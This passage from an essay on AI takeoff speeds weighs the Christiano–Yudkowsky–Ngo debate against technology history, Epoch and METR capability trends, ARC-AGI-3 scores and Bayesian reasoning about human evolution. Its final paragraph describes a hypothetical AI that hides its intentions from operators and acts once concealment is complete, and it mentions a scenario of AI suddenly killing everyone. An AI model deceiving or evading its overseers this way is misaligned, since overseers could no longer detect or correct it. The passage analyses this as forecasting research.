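He also doubts that developers can always reward what they want. They choose what training rewards but don't design the resulting network in detail. Good feedback on difficult work is hard to provide, so developers may train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other skills follow, as Ngo thinks they did with GPT-3. He calls this mismatch between what developers reward and what they want *capabilities misspecification*. If the most useful abilities arise this way, they are by-products, as scientific ability was in humans, and could improve just as unevenly.

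Shah answered, as he had about evolution, that what people select for matters more than what they overlook, and he expected them to select for intelligence. He also found it odd to expect more jumps from less competent researchers, since better understanding can lead to a sudden advance, as he thought it had with nuclear weapons. This is a good answer to the worry about missed ideas but a weaker one to the worry about measurement, because a company can want intelligence and still reward only the parts of it that a test can score.

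If Ngo's doubts about developers are independent of his even odds on simple changes in animals, the chance that both halves of Christiano's argument hold is only 15 per cent. When a reader asked why he had nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, Ngo answered that he became less confident at each level of the argument that he was discussing the right thing. He also gives a reason to expect smooth progress in usefulness even if researchers miss important ideas. People can fill in for whatever an AI system lacks, so it can earn money while it is still bad at parts of a job, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself.

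### How often other technologies have jumped

Christiano relies on the history of technology for his claim that progress is smooth when people aim at it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) is the most systematic check of that history. The researchers collected suggestions of sudden advances, found data on related measures, and compared each new record with the earlier trend, again measuring a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. They called a discontinuity large if it exceeded a century of such progress, and robust if the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

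The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one sudden jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 12 had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, produced all the large, robust jumps. In an average trend, these jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of total progress. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

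AI Impacts also sorted the measures by how close they came to the purpose of the work. A *feature*, such as the size of a ship, is desirable but far from the whole point. A measure of *performance*, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day, is close to what people were trying to achieve. If Christiano is right, features should jump more often than measures of performance.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities of ten years or more | Average per trend | Trends with one of a century or more |
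|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 69% |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0% |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 13% |

Christiano would predict this pattern, but it is weaker than it looks. The performance group has only six trends. Two measures of Royal Navy ships account for 17 of the jumps, and all 17 disappear if one assumes ships had been growing at an accelerating rate.

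The sorting also involves judgement. Christiano expected no jump in how fast information travels, but the telegraph cable of 1858 produced roughly 2,000 years of progress at once in the speed of a short message across the Atlantic. AI Impacts seems to have counted this as a feature, although speed was surely a main reason to send a telegram. Christiano could reply that the cable was useful only for short messages, since it took 16 hours to send 98 words. A broader measure of telecommunications, the amount of data multiplied by the distance it travels, had no jump of even ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015.

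Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, the strength of chess programs and image recognition, had a discontinuity of ten years. In image recognition, a neural network called AlexNet won the main competition in 2012, which bears directly on Ngo's example. The winning error rate fell by about 10 percentage points that year, after falling by 2 or 3 the year before. So when the idea that researchers had dismissed succeeded, it brought several years of progress at once, but not decades. This estimate is rough because there were only two earlier years of results to compare with.

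A search for jumps can also miss changes in the rate of progress. When the researchers compared the land speed record with one long trend, they found no jump equal to ten years of progress, but the record's average growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars. A similar change in the pace of AI progress could matter more than a single large jump.

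### What training rewards

Language models get most of their knowledge from learning to predict text. If a model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, its penalty is −ln *p*, and training reduces the average penalty. Suppose that one word in a million depends on solving a hard problem. If a model learns to solve these problems, raising *p* for those words from 1 to 90 per cent, the average penalty falls by 4.5 millionths. If the model instead makes every word 0.1 per cent more probable, the average penalty falls by about a thousandth, over 200 times as much. Text prediction therefore gives a model little reward for hard reasoning, and any such ability is mostly a by-product.

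In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says that this kind of training can absorb shallow patterns far faster than evolution can add genes. He says this gives AI another way to become capable in some fields, but doesn't rule out a later leap to something more general.

Researchers have argued over whether by-products of text prediction appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed tasks, including arithmetic with several digits, on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) showed that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a sum with one wrong digit gets no credit, scores can stay near zero even as models get steadily more digits right. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du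 et al., 2024) found that some abilities stay at chance level until prediction error falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. So some of the jumps were probably real, and they occurred in abilities that training did not reward directly, which is where Christiano would expect them.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many problems and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the result, for instance by comparing an answer with the known solution or running code. Solving a hard problem earns the whole reward in this kind of training, whereas it barely affected the model's score at predicting text in the example above.

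This looks a lot like the change Christiano proposed for human evolution. An ability that had been a by-product was selected for directly, and then improved faster. The main difference is that developers made the change on purpose. Before 2024, companies already wanted models that could reason well, so usefulness was always a goal and only the training method changed.

Another explanation for the timing is that a model can't learn from its successes until it has some. Suppose it makes 64 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the model will solve only 6 per cent of the problems at least once, and training will have little to reinforce. At a 5 per cent chance, it will solve 96 per cent. Text prediction may have had to produce fairly capable models before the new method could work well. If so, progress in reasoning would have sped up late even if developers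 had aimed at it from the beginning. Ngo similarly argued that some skills might advance rapidly once AI systems had the abilities those skills depend on.

The selection target Christiano had in mind was usefulness in the market. Companies choose which training methods to keep based on that target, and it did not change in 2024. It is also less short-sighted than natural selection, because investors will pay for an ability years before it earns anything. But customers and investors still need to see some sign of progress before they reward it. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) observes that AI models tend to do much better when a task is well defined and success is easy to measure, while real work is messier. Developers may therefore be improving skills that are easy to measure faster than the messier ones customers also need. A later method that rewarded the messier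 skills could bring another burst of progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

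To test whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures and checked how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and a set of mathematics tests. In each, two separate straight lines predicted the data better than a single line or the other curves it tried.

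Reasoning models seem to be the main cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. However, Epoch AI dates the acceleration of the index to April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. METR's measure sped up in October 2024, which fits the release date better. Developers were also spending more on computing power and improving their methods in other ways, so the change of training target may not explain all of the acceleration.

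Even if it does, progress only about doubled in speed. In the earlier example with invented numbers, technological ability improved ten times faster once selection began to favour it, and each change in Hanson's account of economic history sped up growth about a hundredfold. Christiano was wrong if he meant that the field would never begin to reward an ability that its main training method had neglected, but his broader forecast of fairly smooth progress was still largely right after this change.

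AI Impacts' ten-year standard is of little use here. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would take more than 140 points. On Epoch's figures, the entire rise was about 41 points, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. If the best score had kept rising from GPT-4's level by 8 points a year, it would have reached about 154. The actual score is about 20 months ahead of the old trend, but that lead built up over more than two years.

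The individual steps have been small. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year, but that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. At the recent rate, the top score rises by less than 2 points in seven weeks. Small steps are what one would expect if, as Christiano argued, many companies try each promising improvement as soon as they can.

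No company trains its models to raise the index itself, but companies compete on many of the tests in it, so the index is fairly close to what developers aim for. It also averages many tests, so a sudden gain on one barely shows. Its smoothness supports Christiano's account of the past few years, but is little evidence for or against Yudkowsky's central claim, which concerns a leap to a more general kind of mind than developers have built so far.

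### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put it at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Globaia reports a rise from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. The time horizon therefore doubled about 15 times in seven years, or once every six months on average.

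The doublings have become faster. METR's table from January 2026 gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and later estimates have put the doubling time at around four months. An exponential trend like this isn't a discontinuity. It looks dramatic on a graph of hours because each doubling adds about as much as all the earlier ones together.

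The choice of a 50 per cent success rate greatly affects the result. On METR's 2025 version of the test, GPT-5's horizon was only 26 minutes at 80 per cent reliability, according to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, though the doubling time was about the same. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks can't measure them well. A sudden rise or slowdown in the latest figures might therefore come from the test rather than the models.

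Developers have been aiming at abilities very close to those METR measures. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with clear goals, so reinforcement learning on checkable problems should raise the time horizon more than performance at work with vague goals. Steady growth on this measure again fits Christiano's view, but it doesn't address Ngo's worry that less measurable abilities may be lagging and could later catch up quickly.

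AI systems have also begun to speed up AI research. Globaia reports that METR assessed this at Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. METR warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano had predicted that AI would double the speed of AI research before it could do anything more dramatic, so the estimate, if correct, supports him. Such a speedup also makes later trends harder to interpret, because progress can now accelerate without any change in what developers select for.

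### ARC-AGI-3

AI scores have recently risen most sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation that puts an AI system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that people could solve every environment, while the best AI model at the test's release in March scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent by late July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in early September.

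All these scores come from the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its input and memory. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. Changing the harness thus added 37 points to the same model's score. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent was measured with the same harness throughout, so it reflects the models, the way the test turns ability into a score, or both.

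On a demanding test, a moderate improvement in ability can produce a huge jump in score. Suppose, for illustration, that a system solves an environment only if it makes ten correct decisions in a row. If each decision has a 59 per cent chance of being right, the system succeeds about 0.5 per cent of the time. If the chance rises to a little over 95 per cent, it succeeds about 63 per cent of the time. That improvement in each decision would still be impressive in six months, but it is far less abrupt than the change in the final scores.

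ARC-AGI-3 was also new, so there is no earlier trend to compare the rise with. AI systems started near zero, which makes the result close to the first rises from zero that AI Impacts excludes. Once the foundation had published the test, it became an obvious target for developers, and companies advertised their scores on it. Published scores don't show how much of the gain came from practice on similar games and how much from a broader ability to deal with unfamiliar problems.

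This result favors Yudkowsky's view more than the other two measures do. In the six months when the best score rose from almost nothing to well over half, the Epoch index would have risen by only about 7 points at its usual rate. So scores can rise very rapidly on a test designed to measure how well a system handles something new, even while overall progress stays steady. But if the models had gained the kind of general ability Yudkowsky describes, one might expect a comparable leap in everything else, and that did not happen. The result is a problem for Christiano mainly if success at unfamiliar games turns out to predict usefulness well.

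### Christiano's economic test

None of these measures settles whether a takeoff is slow by Christiano's economic test, which requires world output to double in four years before it first doubles in one. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, and the latest has taken more than 20 years. Neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling has happened, so we can't yet tell which will come first.

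The same list shows that the industrial revolution was slow by the equivalent test for longer periods. The doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, and none was more than three times as fast as the one before it. The two apparent exceptions in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) both date from before 3000 BC. In a later discussion, Christiano put the chance that AI will fail his test at about 30 per cent.

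His test can also give different answers for equally smooth progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can do anything people can, so total output is the sum of what AI and people produce. Suppose people's output stays at 1 and AI's output is multiplied by *g* every year. If *g* is more than 2, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI's output reaches 1/(*g* − 2). The table shows how much total output grows in the four years before that.

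| Yearly growth of AI's output | AI's output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output in the previous four years | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2 | 2.85 times | Slow |
| 3 times | 1 | 1.98 times | Fast, narrowly |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 1.50 times | Fast |

AI's output grows at a constant rate in every row, without a jump. The result depends only on whether that rate is above or below about threefold a year. A fast takeoff by this test would therefore not prove Yudkowsky right about the design of minds, nor would a slow one prove that developers had rewarded the right abilities.

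*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people who use economic growth as a stand-in for AI progress should at least add caveats. Yudkowsky, for example, expects the economy to grow by about 5 per cent a year until a very powerful AI suddenly kills everyone. He doubts that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would do much good, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. Ordinary growth is therefore what we would see beforehand if he is right, but also what we would see if no leap were coming.

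## How much one evolutionary case can tell us about AI

AI's record so far fits both a later leap and no leap at all, so AI forecasters still have to decide how much weight to give the human leap. That leap is a single case, and people disagree about why it happened. Probability theory shows which judgements matter most and how far each can change a forecast, though it can't settle the disagreement.

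### Christiano's limit on the evidence

Yudkowsky and Christiano reproduce a passage from Christiano's 2018 essay in which he argued that the human case can change our view of intelligence only to a limited extent. That limit depends on the prior probability of his own explanation, meaning how likely it seemed before considering the evidence. His explanation is that selection did not favor culture and science for a long time and then began to. If that was fairly likely all along, we should have roughly expected a sudden human rise even if intelligence improves smoothly, so the rise shouldn't change our view much.

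Let *L* be the hypothesis that the design space of minds contains large jumps, and *S* the hypothesis that it is smooth. Let *m* be the probability, if *S* is true, that a mismatch between what selection rewarded and what culture needed produced a jump anyway. Suppose the human jump is equally likely under *L* and under *S* with a mismatch, and impossible under *S* without one. The jump is then 1/*m* times as likely under *L* as under *S*, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on *L* by that ratio. If *p* is the prior probability of *L*, its probability after we take the jump into account is

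*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*]

The table starts from a prior of 30 per cent.

| Chance of a mismatch if design space is smooth (*m*) | Likelihood ratio (1/*m*) | Probability of large jumps in design space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 68% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 90% |

The 30 per cent is only an illustration. Someone who starts at 10 per cent would end at 18 per cent if *m* is 0.5 and at 69 per cent if *m* is 0.05, so disagreeing about *m* can matter more than disagreeing about the starting point.

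The ratio 1/*m* is a maximum because a smooth design space might have produced the jump in other ways. Pope's explanation is one, since it needs neither a leap in design nor a long period of neglect. Suppose *m* is 0.2 and Pope's mechanism had an independent 30 per cent chance of producing the jump if *S* is true. The chance that at least one of the two would have produced it is then 44 per cent, and the probability of *L* rises to only 49 per cent instead of 68. So even people who think each explanation is unlikely may have to take the two together seriously.

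### How likely the story was beforehand

Yudkowsky replies that a theory often deserves a low prior if it makes specific claims about the world to excuse the few data points against it. In the formula, this means a small *m*. Christiano's story does require that the relevant abilities did little for reproduction for a long time, that easy improvements were available, and that the rewards then changed. If we give these claims probabilities of 80, 60 and 50 per cent, each assuming the ones before it, *m* is 0.24 and the probability of *L* rises to 64 per cent.

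*m* is hard to judge fairly because everyone already knows that the jump happened, so a story made up to fit it will seem more natural than it should. The best guide is evidence about how often selection fails to make an easy improvement. The guppy experiment and Boyd and Richerson's models of copying both suggest that this can happen, and neither was designed to defend smooth progress in AI. An *m* of 0.05 therefore seems too low, though this evidence doesn't establish a particular figure.

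More cases from evolution would help. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo suggests that evolution may also have missed two other leaps for a long time. One is the origin of multicellular life, and the other is the Cambrian explosion, when many of the main animal groups appeared within a geologically short period. But like the human case, these are ambiguous, because they might show that selection often acts late on a good opportunity or that biological design spaces often contain large jumps.

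Yudkowsky also argues that humans are not the only case that is awkward for Christiano's view. One of his other examples is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which did far better than researchers in the field expected even after the success of its predecessor. If Christiano needed a separate excuse for each of three jumps, and each excuse had an independent chance of one half, the ratio would be 8 and the probability of *L* would reach 77 per cent. But a fair calculation would also include technologies that improved steadily, and it would have to account for the fact that we may learn little about the design of minds from the history of aircraft or protein prediction.

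### When both explanations are true

The design space of minds could contain large jumps even if selection also neglected culture. Suppose a mismatch had a 50 per cent chance whichever kind of design space is real, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Design space | Mismatch | Before considering the jump | After considering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large jumps | Yes | 15% | 23% |
| Large jumps | No | 15% | 23% |
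| Smooth | Yes | 35% | 54% |
| Smooth | No | 35% | 0% |

The sudden rise of human intelligence makes both explanations more likely. The probability of large jumps in design space rises from 30 to 46 per cent, and the probability of a mismatch rises from 50 to 77 per cent.

If biologists proved that there was a mismatch, only two rows of the table would remain, and the probability of large jumps would fall back to its starting value of 30 per cent. Proving Christiano's account would therefore cancel the evidence from humans, but it would not make a leap in AI less likely than it seemed before we considered that evidence. To that extent, Yudkowsky is right to complain that Christiano returns to smoothness as a default without arguing for it. Any further confidence in smooth progress has to come from elsewhere, such as the history of technology or AI's own record.

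Yudkowsky would probably reject one of the assumptions behind the table. He thinks humans are evidence about design space even if selection favoured something else, because so few added genes made them capable in so many new fields. If a gain that broad was twice as likely with large jumps in design space as without them, even with a mismatch, then proof of a mismatch would leave the probability of large jumps at 46 per cent. The disagreement would then be about the breadth of the human gain as well as its timing.

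*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that Christiano's argument from changing selection doesn't really work, but that evolution still provides little evidence about whether to expect discontinuities.

### Why "yes" seemed to support both sides

Ngo's first question was whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. His readers disagreed about which answer would be evidence for sudden progress in AI.

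Two readers disagreed about whether a sudden advance in AI is more likely if simple changes could have transformed a chimpanzee or if they could not. One thought it more likely if they could not, because our ancestors must then have crossed a fairly sharp threshold on the way from something like a chimpanzee, and developers who train larger and larger neural networks might cross one too. The other thought it more likely if they could, because a simple change might then transform a neural network, whereas researchers might never find a complicated one. Shah thought simple changes obviously could have transformed a chimpanzee, since humans evolved somehow, and that the real question was whether AI researchers would fail to find such changes.

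The confusion arises because the question doesn't specify how the gain is divided among the changes. Suppose cultural ability runs from 0 to 100, and someone selects for it from the start.

| What would improve the animal's culture | Do simple changes help a chimpanzee? | Result of selecting for culture from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ten small changes that each add 10 points | Yes | Steady progress |
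| One small change that adds 100 points | Yes | A jump, probably early |
| One small change that adds 100 points, but only after other abilities are nearly human | No | A jump, probably late |

A "yes" supports Christiano's view if the gain comes in ten parts and Yudkowsky's if it comes all at once. A "no" can also support Yudkowsky's view, because a change that doesn't help a chimpanzee might greatly help an animal with better memory or social skills.

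Ngo asked whether other species lack the beginnings of culture because evolution overlooked them, or because they aren't very useful until an animal is close to human in other respects. If evolution overlooked them, that favors Christiano's view, because a breeder could have started selecting for them much earlier. But it doesn't show that the breeder's progress would have been smooth, which depends on how much each successful change added. For this reason, one participant suggested that Ngo had been too quick to treat the question as decisive.

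### The 85 per cent calculation

The reader who thought "no" favoured a leap also turned Ngo's estimates into a forecast. Ngo had put the chance of a "yes" at 50 per cent for his first question and at 30 per cent for his second, which was whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. If Christiano's argument needs both, the chance that it fails is

1 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.85

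On these numbers, the reader thought, Ngo should have moved much further towards expecting a fast takeoff.

The multiplication assumes that the two answers are independent, which Ngo doubted. Clever researchers might find a smooth route through a very uneven design space, and researchers who overlook ideas for years while computers improve could cause a jump even in a fairly smooth one. If the answers could be related in any way, the chance that both are "yes" could be anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent, so the chance that Christiano's argument fails would be between 70 and 100 per cent.

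The failure of Christiano's argument does not prove that AI will take off quickly. Ngo described four levels of debate. The first is the claim that AI systems will improve themselves very fast. The second is the human case, which is one piece of support for that claim. The third is Christiano's response to that support, and the fourth is Ngo's response to Christiano. By the fourth level, Ngo said, people have left out most of the relevant considerations.

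Suppose someone gives a sudden takeoff a 30 per cent chance if Christiano's answer succeeds and a 50 per cent chance if it fails. Before reading Ngo, they think success and failure are equally likely, so their forecast is 40 per cent. After reading him, they put the chance of failure at 85 per cent, which raises their forecast to 47 per cent. The forecast rises by only 7 points, even though the estimated chance of failure rises by 35.

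A "no" to the second question means only that people will sometimes miss a simple and powerful improvement. They could miss several for a few years each without causing anything like the human jump. Christiano's forecast is also already much faster than mainstream ones, so Ngo thought that even settling the whole debate would have relatively few implications for AI safety work. He was more interested in testing both men's views against the possibility that AI merely makes the economy grow at a faster but steady rate.

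### What every civilisation would find

Everyone who studies the human jump belongs to a lineage that made it. This complicates another argument from evolution to AI, which is that a blind process produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to do it before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human-level minds, and most planets with life produce such minds. In the other, evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. In both cases, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the conditions for making an observation restrict what the observer can see.

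Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now about 99 per cent. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn which rooms you might be in, and equally likely afterwards.

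If we use only the Self-Sampling Assumption and count only evolved intelligent beings, we can't infer from our existence whether intelligence evolves easily. If we add the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence favours easy evolution so strongly that almost no other evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

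The argument about suddenness is less vulnerable, because observers are bound to find that their ancestors became intelligent, but not that it happened abruptly. If gradual routes to science were much more common than sudden ones, most civilisations would have reached it gradually. The suddenness of the human case therefore remains evidence, though its strength still depends on *m*.

Observer selection does weaken the inference that human intelligence was easy to evolve because it evolved quickly. Shulman and Bostrom quote an analogy by Hanson in which people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but we hear only about the people who open all five in time. In those attempts, the three hardest locks take about equally long, because anyone who was slow at one of them ran out of time. Even a lock that would take a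 million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the attempts we hear about. Likewise, we can't conclude that any species in our ancestors' position would probably have evolved human intelligence just because our ancestors did so within a few million years of splitting from those of chimpanzees.

The same model limits how many very unlikely steps are likely to have happened in that period. A step is hard if it would take longer on average than the whole time for which Earth can support life. On planets where every hard step happens in time, the steps tend to be spread across the available time. If Earth stays habitable for another 1.1 billion years and there were seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of such planets would have completed them as early as ours did. If the last of the seven has just happened, the chance that any of the other six happened in the past 6 million years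 is about 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since the split from chimpanzees.

The evolution of human intelligence may have involved no hard steps, in which case ordinary selection could have produced it fairly reliably once the conditions were right. A single hard step would fit the idea of a large jump in design space, but it would also suggest that AI researchers might take a long time to find that step, unless they can learn where to look by studying humans.

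### Crows, elephants and octopuses

Other intelligent animals are useful evidence because humans could have existed without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to apes in several mental abilities. When similar traits evolve independently like this, it is called *convergent evolution*.

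It suggests that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal without extraordinary luck. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three ways to interpret this. Human-level intelligence may also evolve fairly easily, it may be a hard step from the level of a crow or chimpanzee, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually good basic design for a brain. In the last case, observer selection could still be hiding a lot of luck, because all these animals inherited the same design.

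Eyes show how a shared inheritance can make a trait look easier to evolve than it is. They developed separately in many lineages, but they all use related light-sensitive proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Crows, elephants and primates may also share a more recent piece of luck, since their lineages all flourished after most dinosaurs went extinct.

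Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee a similar mind either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an octopus or crow might rely on methods that can't develop much further, just as a chess program can beat any human without being close to general intelligence. Octopuses are also a test of the cultural explanation. Most live only a year or two and never learn from their parents, so even a very clever octopus leaves no knowledge to the next generation. That fits the views of Henrich and Pope well, although an octopus brain may also lack something Yudkowsky would consider essential.

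The fact that crows and elephants have not built a technological civilisation is only weak evidence that the step from clever animal to something like a human was hard. The first species to build one can take over the place that later ones would have occupied, and humans have already driven many animals to extinction. Most civilisations would therefore have no equally intelligent neighbours, even on planets where a second species would eventually have reached the same level. The lack of a crow civilisation also leaves open whether crows lack a mental ability or merely a reason to accumulate knowledge.

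### Which conclusions carry over to AI

Byrnes separates the process that searches for a mind from the mind it finds. Evolution was the search process that produced the human brain, while researchers and their training methods do the searching in AI. A mind's effects on the world are a third level, and an argument that works at one level may fail at another.

Christiano's explanation makes evolution, viewed as a search process, a poor guide to timing but better evidence that AI is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and that it often worked against larger brains because of their drawbacks. If such a process could produce human intelligence without great luck, people who aim for it directly should need far less searching. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much less, since the reduction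 in computation might be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. Evolution's neglect of intelligence, which makes a sudden human rise less surprising, therefore also makes human-level AI look easier to reach, unless observer selection hides the fact that human intelligence was an extraordinary accident.

The human case proves that a physical mind can master both handaxes and nuclear reactors. Neither mismatched selection nor observer selection weakens that proof, because even a very lucky accident shows that something is possible. But the human case provides much less evidence about the designs that AI developers are likely to try. A small addition to an ape's brain could be useless to a language model, or the model might already have an equivalent. Applying *L* to AI requires evidence that large jumps also exist in the part of design space that developers are searching.

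Humans show that a mind's effects can grow much faster than the mind itself. AI Impacts says that evolution seems to have produced discontinuous progress in the returns to intelligence, if not in intelligence itself. But the timing of farming and science depended on population, writing and institutions, whereas an AI system can start with human knowledge, though it may have to wait for regulators and customers.

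AI could also have abrupt effects for reasons that have no obvious parallel in human evolution. Yudkowsky imagines a system that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from the people running it. Since they would probably still catch it, it does nothing suspicious. A slightly better system that can hide everything no longer has that reason to hold back. A small, smooth improvement in ability could therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour.
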